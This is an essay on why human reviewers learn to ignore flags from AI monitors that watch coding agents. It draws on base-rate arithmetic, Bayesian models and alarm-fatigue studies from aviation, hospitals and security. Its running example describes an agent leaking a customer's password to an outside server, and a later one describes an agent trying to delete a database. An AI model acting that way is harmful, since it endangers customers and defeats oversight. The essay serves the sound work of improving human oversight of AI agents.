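# How people learn to discount an entire source of AI warnings

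## Warnings, false alarms and what it means to discount a source

Organisations that use AI systems commonly have a second system monitor the first. This monitor, often an AI model itself, examines the other system's behaviour, for instance the log of everything a coding agent did in one session. When something looks wrong, it raises a flag, which is a warning to a human reviewer, who decides whether to act. Monitoring of this kind is new, so most of what researchers know about how people respond to flags comes from older systems that warn of rare dangers in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, and from disaster sirens. In those settings, a flag is usually called an alarm or alert.

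Suppose a reviewer has opened sixty flags from one monitor this week, and all were false alarms, raised because the agent had used a test password or deleted its own temporary files. The sixty-first flag looks much like the others, and the reviewer closes it after glancing at the monitor's name, even though this time the agent had sent a customer's password to an outside server.

The first sixty flags were false alarms because nothing was wrong in those sessions. The opposite error is a miss, a real problem that the monitor does not flag. The monitor caught the problem at flag sixty-one, so that flag was not a miss, but the result was the same as if it had been.

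How many errors of each kind a monitor makes depends partly on its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a simulated flying task and an imperfect alert for aircraft on a collision course. At a high threshold, the alert produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 aircraft. At a low threshold, it produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms, so the total didn't change. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically choose the low setting because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Some papers score safety instead of suspicion, so a higher threshold means more flags, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026).

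Wickens and Colcombe also use two terms from the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the monitor raises a flag, and reliance means acting as if all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mostly wear down compliance, while misses mostly wear down reliance. The reviewer above has stopped complying but may still be relying on the monitor, assuming that any session without a flag is fine. In that case, no one is checking either the flagged sessions or the unflagged ones.

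### Why a good monitor can be wrong most of the time

Sixty false alarms in a row sound like proof of a bad monitor. They aren't, if the problem is rare enough.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the problem is present, is 0.01%. The company's monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

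The share of flags that are right is the monitor's precision, which researchers also call its positive predictive value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it directly:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the precision is 0.000095 ÷ (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.94%. At that precision, there is a 57% chance that sixty alarms in a row will all be false, so the reviewer's week was ordinary.

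Catching more of the harmful sessions hardly helps. A monitor that caught all ten would have a precision of 0.99%. What matters is the false-alarm rate, because it applies to a group ten thousand times as large:

| False-alarm rate | False flags | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

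At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half the flags are right, and the chance of ten false flags in a row is roughly one in 800.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects hackers. He imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events and two attacks a day. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson claimed that a low share of correct alarms would quickly "teach" the security officer to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about the officer's behavior was a plausible conjecture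 based on studies of power stations and other industrial plants. Axelsson acknowledged that he had no experiments from computer security to support it.

Figures from working systems suggest that his scenario was, if anything, generous. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. For AI monitors, the evidence comes from test sets. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors for AI agents and found that 39.4% to 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and the dataset. That is about as good as the third row of the table. But test sets usually contain a far higher share of unsafe sessions than live traffic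 does, so the same monitors would probably do much worse in use.

A false-alarm rate can also look better than it is if a developer quotes it per step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts a false alarm whenever a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step, which is how a reviewer would experience it. If each step has an independent 0.01% chance of a false flag, a harmless session of 200 steps has about a 2% chance of producing at least one. Counted per session, a monitor that seemed to belong in the third row is worse than the one in the first.

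### Discounting, overload, habituation and disagreement

Source discounting means giving a warning less weight because of who or what issued it, regardless of its content. As the story is told, the reviewer who closed flag sixty-one did this, dismissing the flag because of which monitor had raised it. But an outsider who saw only that a real flag went unheeded could not have known the reason, since several other causes can produce the same record.

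The simplest reason people ignore warnings is that there are too many to check. If each flag takes twenty minutes, 1,010 flags take about 337 hours, so even a reviewer who fully trusted the monitor would leave most of them unread.

Habituation, in which people stop noticing a signal because they have seen it so often, requires no false alarms. Psychologists define it as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", excluding tiredness of the senses or muscles. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Activity in regions that handle vision and attention fell steadily with repetition, and the decline was broadly similar for warnings and ordinary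 screens. The pictures had no consequences, so nobody in the scanner found out that a warning was wrong. People could presumably also habituate to a monitor with perfect precision if all its flags looked alike. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021), a review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures, although some of that drop must come from people having already read the text.

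People can also discount a source without becoming habituated to its warnings. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded false alarms. One resident told Nautilus that the siren would still give her a rush of panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". Discounting does not require overload either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, a participant said that staff did not rely on the poor alerts in their records system, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

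Finally, a reviewer may read a flag, look at the evidence and decide that the monitor is wrong in this case. This is part of a reviewer's job, and it differs from discounting the source, which means dismissing the flag without looking at the evidence. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this kind of review on commercial face recognition, where the software identifies two photographs as the same person and a human checks the match. At the strictest security setting, untrained reviewers caught about 80% of the software's false matches. Their ability to tell true matches from false was only moderate, so they must have rejected some genuine matches too, but they made those mistakes after looking at the faces.

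Distinguishing these causes matters because they need different remedies, and the wrong one can waste a lot of money. Hiring more reviewers helps with overload but does little about discounting, since the new reviewers will see the same run of false flags and draw the same conclusion. Changing the colour or wording of flags may help people who no longer notice them, but a louder siren would not help the resident of Carnation, who already hears it and discounts it. Discounting calls for a better record and a way to let reviewers know that the record has improved. Disagreement over a single flag may need no remedy.

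Few studies separate the causes of what hospitals call alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians and more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts would accept fewer reminders. If the cause was habituation, which the researchers call desensitization, acceptance of a new reminder would start high and then fall.

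The six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow showed no such decline, and the number of patients or visits made no difference. Each additional reminder per visit cut the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient cut it by 10%. Ancker and colleagues count both results as evidence of overload, but the second could also reflect discounting. They chose repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, and they cite the finding from other fields that people respond less as they learn that an alarm is unreliable. A clinician who dismisses a repeat unread for that reason is discounting it, even if there is time to read it.

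Much of the medical literature still does not separate these things. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) explicitly treats alert fatigue as one construct, covering both high rates of override and the shift towards quick, shallow judgement. This may be enough to describe a problem on a ward, but it gives little help to someone choosing between more staff, a new design and a better monitor. By contrast, *Warning fatigue*, Brenda Mackie's thesis on bushfire warnings in Australia, surveyed people in at-risk communities and found that warning fatigue had five parts, with trust and credibility separate from over-warning and from false alarms.

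### Breznitz, and when discounting goes too far

Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond to warnings less, or more slowly, after experiencing false alarms. The first book-length treatment of the idea, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984) by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, was based on laboratory experiments in which people faced the threat of an electric shock. In one setup, three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point before it. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A came on. Breznitz tracked fear and protective behaviour as separate responses and designed an experiment to separate the two, the same split that the resident of Carnation describes. Later chapters cover the credibility of warning systems and attempts to restore it by explaining what caused the false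 alarms.

In the familiar version of the fable, the boy who cries wolf is lying. Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, tells what she describes as the original, in which the wolf really came each time, but the villagers' noise scared it off before they saw it. They mistook a series of true warnings for false ones. People could make a similar mistake with an AI monitor. If its flag leads an engineer to pause an agent just before it does damage, the log will have nothing wrong in it.

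Discounting a source of warnings can be the best response, because a source that is usually wrong deserves less weight than one that is usually right. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) paid people to run a simulated chemical plant in which they could not check whether an alarm was true. A right response earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so acting on alarms was better than ignoring them only if more than half were right. When just 10% were right, the best policy was to ignore them all. Participants still responded to some, so by that standard they discounted too little. They also rated the worst alarms as more accurate than they were and the best as less accurate, and underrating the best alarms is the more worrying mistake for anybody with a good monitor.

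A reviewer of AI flags, by contrast, can open the log and check, and missing a real problem can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. A flag is worth checking if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm that checking would prevent, outweighs the time the check takes. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, there are about 106 flags for every true one, so at twenty minutes per flag, reviewers spend about 35 hours for each harmful session they find. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a leaked customer database, but far too much for finding an agent that uses the wrong date format, so a reviewer can sensibly close date-format flags unread.

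Even the poor monitor is very informative, since a flagged session in the example is about 1,900 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes a similar dilemma for security teams, in which acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

A reviewer discounts a monitor too much when they give its flags less weight than its record supports, given what is at stake. This can happen when a bad record on one kind of flag leads the reviewer to distrust the monitor's other flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI systems over scientific papers and had a panel judge their complaints about copies without planted errors. For the leading systems, the panel found that 30% of complaints about the mathematics were clearly false on astrophysics papers and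 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints. An author who ignored such a system because of its mathematical complaints would also miss its general complaints, which are its most dependable. Reviewers may also discount other monitors in the same queue because they distrust one of them.

People can also keep discounting a source after it has improved. If the company cuts its monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, about half of the flags would be correct. A reviewer who closes flags without reading them would notice that there were fewer, but not that they were more accurate.

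## How reviewers learn to dismiss a source

A new reviewer starts with some expectation of how often the monitor is right. Each time the reviewer checks the log for a flag and finds nothing wrong, that expectation drops a little. As it drops, the reviewer puts less effort into each flag, going from a full check to a glance at the summary. After enough false alarms, the reviewer closes flags without reading them.

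### What a run of false flags should teach

Statisticians often model this kind of learning with a Beta distribution, a curve that describes someone's beliefs about an unknown proportion, in this case the monitor's precision. The curve has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a ÷ (a + b). A reviewer who knows nothing about the monitor might consider every precision from 0% to 100% equally likely. This uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and its average is one half. Each correct flag adds 1 to a, and each false flag adds 1 to b. After 20 false flags in a row, the reviewer's beliefs follow Beta(1, 21), so the expected precision is 1 in 22.

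The estimate falls quickly at first and then slowly. Five false flags bring it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7, while the sixty in the earlier example bring it to 1 in 62. One correct flag after twenty false ones would nearly double it, to 2 in 23.

A reviewer's conclusion depends a lot on what they expected at the start. Suppose the monitor's developer tells a second reviewer to expect about one correct flag in a hundred, so this reviewer starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior. Twenty false flags then lower the estimate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 120. The same flags that led the first reviewer to conclude that the monitor is much worse than expected are consistent with what the second was told to expect.

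In the model, all of a monitor's flags are alike and its precision never changes. Real reviewers could keep separate tallies for flags about passwords and flags about deleted files, and they may give recent flags more weight than old ones. The model is still a useful benchmark because it shows how pessimistic a careful person should be after a run of false flags.

### When a check still pays

Written as a formula, the earlier rule is that a check pays when

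precision × loss from a missed incident > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and a missed incident loses the organisation 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work. The check is then justified at any precision above 1 in 600. After 20 false flags, the precision the first reviewer expects is still 27 times that. A reviewer who starts from a uniform prior would have to see 598 false flags in a row before expected precision fell to the break-even point. The earlier monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate was right about once in 106 flags, which is well above break-even. Each 10-minute check of its flags would save about 56 minutes of work on average.

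This rule holds only if a check always finds the problem early enough to prevent the whole loss. If checks prevent only half the loss on average, the break-even precision doubles to 1 in 300. Ten minutes per check is also an underestimate if the queue is full, because each check then displaces another that might have been more valuable.

The reviewer loses the ten minutes from their own day, usually from work that a manager measures, but the 100 hours fall mostly on customers and on the engineers who clean up. The reviewer may get some of the blame, but only if the incident comes to light and somebody traces it back to the closed flag. Suppose the reviewer therefore loses two hours, on average, to a missed incident. The table shows what each party should expect to lose if the reviewer closes the next flag unread.

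| False flags in a row | Expected precision | Organisation's expected loss | Reviewer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 50 hours | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 1 in 7 | 14 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 8.3 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 1 in 22 | 4.5 hours | 5.5 minutes |
| 60 | 1 in 62 | 1.6 hours | 2 minutes |
| 598 | 1 in 600 | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |

After ten false flags, a ten-minute check is no longer worthwhile for the reviewer, but it remains worthwhile for the organisation for another 588 flags. A reviewer who stops at flag eleven may therefore understand the monitor accurately and be choosing sensibly, given the job's incentives. More training in how the monitor works would not change that choice.

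Laboratory evidence suggests that people adjust their response to warnings according to what they gain or lose by responding. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, paid people both to do a tracking task accurately and to respond quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when the warnings had high precision and mostly slowly when precision was low. At middling-to-low precision, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer. The researchers both set the payments and defined good performance, so the participants' interests matched the researchers' goals. In a company, employees' incentives can conflict with the organisation's goals, and people who respond well to those incentives will then serve the organisation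 badly.

### How often people respond to unreliable alarms

The best-known laboratory result on the cry-wolf effect concerns how often people respond to alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. They responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms in the least reliable set and three-quarters in the most reliable. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

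Matching is usually a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true, and right and wrong decisions count equally, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right 62.5% of the time. At very low precision, matching is close to ignoring the monitor. A reviewer who matched the 0.94% precision in the earlier example would open nine or ten of about 1,010 flags. If the reviewer chose them without regard to their content, the chance that at least one was real would be about 9%.

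That is an extrapolation, since 0.94% is far below anything Bliss and his co-authors tested. Bliss (1993) found in his dissertation on the experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

The chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey covered a wider range of alarm reliability, from 10% to 90%, and found matching only in the lower part. At 50% and below, people responded at roughly the rate at which they believed the alarms were right. The response rate rose sharply between 50% and 70%, and at both 70% and 90% people responded to more than nine alarms in ten. They seem to have had a level of reliability in mind above which they followed alarms without further thought.

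Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 university students steered a simulated drone while looking for human figures in sets of four photographs. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe", and 70% of its alarms were correct. Students could switch screens to check the photographs themselves, but doing so made their steering somewhat worse. Over 100 trials, the average rate at which they reported a threat based only on the aid's alarm rose from 29% to 54%. This movement towards the alarms' 70% precision looks like probability matching when only the averages are plotted.

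The average did not describe most individual students. By the last 25 trials, 31 of the 41 students were following alarms blindly either more than 90% of the time or less than 10% of the time, split almost evenly between the two. Schuler and Yang read this as most people eventually either following the aid or discarding it. The low group is harder to interpret, since it would include students who looked at the photographs after every alarm as well as students who ignored the alarms. Either way, a manager who sees only that a team opens half its flags cannot tell whether each reviewer opens half or some open all of them and others open none.

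People don't always learn to dismiss invalid warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment by Joachim Meyer, participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were trying to judge.

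### The 70% rule and its limits

A 2007 literature review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed a minimum reliability for a useful aid. As Schuler and Yang summarise it, automation that performs correctly less than about 70% of the time may not be worth using. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% and add that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better without it.

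The number refers to reliability, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the aid classifies correctly. Reliability is very different from precision when problems are rare. The monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate classifies 99% of sessions correctly, so it easily passes the test, although 99% of its flags are false. A monitor that never raised a flag would classify 99.99% correctly. The experiments behind the rule mostly used problems that occurred in a large share of trials, where reliability and precision are closer.

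Even in the laboratory, 70% is not a reliable cutoff. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images with help from red and green cues. Some of the cueing systems were right about 81% of the time, by the paper's figures, yet students who had already practised the task did not do significantly better with them. They would have scored higher by obeying the cues without looking at the image. Whether an aid helps therefore depends on both how good it is and how people combine it with their own judgement.

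### What false alarms do when the monitor is silent

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance began as a theory of what people ought to do. Compliance should depend on the monitor's precision, and reliance on the chance that nothing is wrong when the monitor is silent (its negative predictive value). Misses barely affect precision, so they should not change compliance, and false alarms should not change reliance. In the running example, few of the monitor's flags are right, but only about 1 in 200,000 of its unflagged sessions is harmful. A reviewer would therefore have good reason to doubt the flags but no reason to worry more about unflagged sessions.

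Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. One group worked unaided. The others had a synthesised voice that announced these failures, and the researchers told them in advance whether it would be perfect, raise false alarms or miss failures. Over 80 trials, the false-alarm-prone voice announced all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, for a precision of 56%. The miss-prone voice raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

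The false alarms reduced compliance so much that students responded to real failures more slowly than they would have with no aid. When the voice was correct, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 for those with the miss-prone one. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the same kind of trial. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93% of the true alarms, presumably after checking the gauge.

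The joystick steering results conflict with the theory. Dixon and colleagues measured steering only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or spoken alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But their steering error averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none, apparently because they were watching the gauge anyway. False alarms had lowered both reliance and compliance, while misses had lowered only reliance.

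Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. This is right for the gauge task, where students with the false-alarm-prone aid were both slower and less accurate than those with the miss-prone one. The two groups did not differ significantly on the steering task, and each had only seven or eight people. The ranking also may not carry over to AI monitoring, where nobody can read 100,000 sessions to make up for what a monitor misses. The students could make up for a miss by watching one gauge, and with the miss-prone aid they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

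Reliance may drop because people notice false alarms more readily than misses and so come to think the aid is generally bad. The experiment with blurred digits partly tested this idea. Wiczorek and colleagues displayed a coloured cue on every trial, red for a threat and green for none, and told participants afterwards whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible. Even so, people relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right but gave them no measurable weight when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were right in both conditions. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no effect on compliance with the red. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so when they lose confidence in a system, they first become less willing to rely on the absence of a warning.

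Two other experiments did not find the effect so clearly. In Wickens and Colcombe's collision-alert study, a lower threshold reduced compliance, but the pilots performed better on their flying task. These results may be compatible. The lower threshold also reduced misses, so the pilots had good reason to rely more on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a perfect one, and neither missed anything, so the false-alarm-prone aid could not offer that advantage.

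The other exception is *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), an experiment with 88 people on a simulated flight task. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. There was a sign that false alarms affected reliance indirectly, through trust, but only in the half of participants whom the researchers had put under high risk.

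Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar effect of risk in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. Their 72 students could give up two points to look at an image again, with ten points at stake on each decision. The researchers described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue. When the system was prone to false alarms, the cancer-screening group often re-checked both the alarms and the all-clears, while the tissue-sorting group re-checked both much less often. So the effect on reliance probably depends on how much people think is at stake. If an AI monitor that looks for serious misconduct raises a run of false flags, conscientious reviewers could start checking the unflagged sessions too, where they would find very little.

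People who doubt an alarm don't necessarily ignore it. In experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, people mostly checked alarms when they could do so with reasonable effort.

### Whether the cause is distrust or calculation

People who stop responding to a noisy alarm usually say they don't trust it, but distrust may not be why they stop. They may have decided, more or less consciously, that responding isn't worth the effort, and their low trust ratings may be a by-product of that decision. Researchers use mediation analysis to test whether trust ratings statistically account for the link between an alarm's reliability and people's behaviour.

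Chancey and Handley found that trust accounted for the link between false alarms and compliance, but not the link between misses and reliance. They asked about three aspects of trust: the system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Under high risk, purpose was the aspect that connected false alarms to compliance. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), Eric Chancey's dissertation on the same 88 people, adds that false alarms first lowered people's opinion of the system's performance, which then affected the other two aspects. That order makes sense because a false alarm directly reveals how well the system performs. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, an earlier experiment with 44 people, trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but none of its effect on how quickly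 they reacted.

Wiczorek and Manzey found no such role for trust. People's estimates of how often the alarms were right predicted how often they responded, and adding their trust ratings did not improve the prediction. Trust was lowest for alarms that were right half the time and somewhat higher for alarms that were right only 10% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey think participants were rating how predictable the alarms were, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong is quite predictable. Trust may have mattered less in this study because participants couldn't check the alarms and so had little chance to learn how the system worked.

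If reviewers ignore flags because they distrust the monitor, explaining what went wrong might persuade them to act on flags again. If they ignore flags because they have judged that checking isn't worth the effort, they will start again when flags become more accurate or easier to check, or when missing a real one has worse consequences for them. The evidence does not settle which reason matters more, and both could apply to the same person. But a company should be wary of using a survey to decide, because the pattern Wiczorek and Manzey found suggests that reviewers could report moderate trust in a monitor even after they had almost stopped acting on its flags.

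The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Wickens and Colcombe note that people's dependence on an aid can vary with how obvious its errors are, and cite experiments on a target-search task. In the first, an aid missed either easy or difficult targets. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less on difficult ones too, disagreed with it more, and did worse overall as a result. False alarms had much the same effect as misses.

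An AI monitor's mistakes on easy cases are often a poor guide to how it will do on hard ones, because what is easy for a machine can differ from what is easy for a person. A monitor might flag a password that any engineer can see is a dummy, and also be very good at spotting a slow leak of data across forty steps of a log. A reviewer who sees the password mistake several times a day is likely to underrate the monitor's ability to find leaks, which is where the reviewer most needs help. Reviewers naturally make this inference because people who get easy cases wrong usually get hard ones wrong too. Two monitors with the same precision could therefore lose their reviewers' attention at quite different speeds, depending on how obviously wrong their false alarms look.

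### Why dismissal lasts

A reviewer who stops checking flags no longer finds out whether they are right. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a general version of this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They explored the idea that people and organisations often look averse to risk or change because experience limits what they go on to learn. Observers usually attribute this aversion to character or culture.

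Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that learners who pursue what they think is good and avoid what they think is bad will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Suppose 20% of a monitor's flags are right, and reviewers start from a uniform prior and stop checking once they expect fewer than 1 flag in 12 to be right. A reviewer whose first three flags are all correct will expect 80% of flags to be right. This is far too optimistic, but the reviewer keeps checking, so the estimate comes down towards 20%. A reviewer whose first 11 flags are all false will expect 1 in 13 to be right, and will stop. The chance of such a start is 0.8 to the power of 11, so about 9% of reviewers in a large team would abandon the monitor after their first 11 flags, although it is more than good enough by their own standard. More would do so later, after other unlucky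 runs. None of them has made an error of reasoning, but because they have stopped checking, they won't find out that they were unlucky.

A milder version of this happens when reviewers check less often but don't stop. Denrell extends the theory to learners who take smaller samples of whatever they think is worse. Suppose a reviewer has seen 60 false flags in a row before an update cuts the monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, so that about half of its flags are right. Under the Beta model, the reviewer needs 58 more checks, half of them finding a real problem, before the expected precision reaches even 25%. If the reviewer opens only one flag in ten, those checks require about 580 flags. The improved monitor raises about 20 flags per 100,000 sessions, so this would take roughly three million sessions.

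A reviewer who has stopped reading a monitor's flags entirely can still learn from incidents. If a flag the reviewer closed unread was right, the damage may come to light weeks later, and someone may trace it back to the flag. This is a slow way to discover that the monitor has improved, and it works only after the damage is done. Some incidents also never come to light, and others are never traced to a flag.

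Most of the experiments above could not show this effect, because participants did not have to check an alarm to find out whether it was true. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student's response had been correct. Schuler and Yang also gave feedback after each trial, which may be one reason their students followed the aid more over time. A reviewer who closes a flag gets no such feedback, so laboratory results probably understate how long dismissal lasts at work.

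The closest evidence on AI is about advice more than warnings. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research on why people are reluctant to use algorithms. People who decide not to act on a machine's recommendation often never find out whether it was correct, which biases what they learn about the machine. The researchers argue that lack of trust is only part of the reason people fail to use algorithms well. Persuading reviewers to trust a monitor more would therefore do little for a company if they still never saw whether its flags were correct.

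None of the laboratory experiments in this section used a language model to produce the warnings. Participants responded to coloured lights, cockpit sounds and synthetic voices, and the precision of these warnings was never below 10%. A language model can explain each flag in ordinary prose, which might help a reviewer to pick out the serious flags and dismiss only the type that keeps being wrong, such as flags about test passwords. But a fluent explanation of a non-existent problem takes longer to read than a red light, and may make the mistake look worse when the reviewer finds it.

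## Whether false alarms have the same effect in real workplaces

A field study of air traffic controllers found no cry-wolf effect, even though the alarm they work with is often wrong. The alarm, called a conflict alert, warns that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts in the United States. They judged 45% of the alerts false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

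Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that centres with more false alarms had more true alerts that nobody acted on, or slower responses. Both would be expected if false alarms had taught controllers to ignore the system. In a conference version of the study covering five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), they also found that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where more alerts were false.

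Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. Wickens and colleagues sorted the alerts into true and false and found no sign that the extra non-responses were to true ones, so the controllers seem to have been dismissing false alerts correctly. A manager who counted only responses would probably have concluded that there was a cry-wolf effect.

### Why controllers kept heeding their alerts

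Controllers watch the traffic on radar throughout a shift, so they don't depend on the alert to notice a conflict. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often told a pilot to change course before the alert came on.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low, using recordings from 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres handling high-altitude traffic, or to 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself.

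Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, while Wickens and colleagues called 45% false. The two groups were counting different things. A nuisance alert can be correct by the system's own rules but useless to the controller, who has already seen the conflict and dealt with it. AI monitors will produce flags like this too. If an engineer has already stopped an agent from deleting a database, a flag about the attempt is accurate but wastes the engineer's time.

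The air traffic result is not conclusive. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true, which is too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for the research by Allendoerfer and colleagues because in several incidents controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues also warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers, but they did not measure whether this had happened.

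A more serious limitation concerns conflicts that controllers found hard to visualise. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the alerting system for these conflicts but complied with it less. Alerts are most useful in these cases because controllers are less likely to spot the danger unaided. The conditions that protected controllers from the cry-wolf effect also made the alerts less necessary, whereas companies usually buy AI monitors to find things their staff would otherwise miss.

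The precision was also far better than the 0.94% in the earlier example of an AI monitor. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), a study from West Africa, reports a precision much closer to that figure. It covers all 315 short-term conflict alerts from one upper-airspace system between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that only two were true, a precision of 0.6%. In most of the false ones, the system had shown a single aircraft twice, because radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts gave different positions, and had then warned that the two would collide.

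Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers about these alerts. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while the other seven said they just inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen of the 26 said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation. There were no incidents in the 11 months, but only two alerts were true, so there was little opportunity for an incident.

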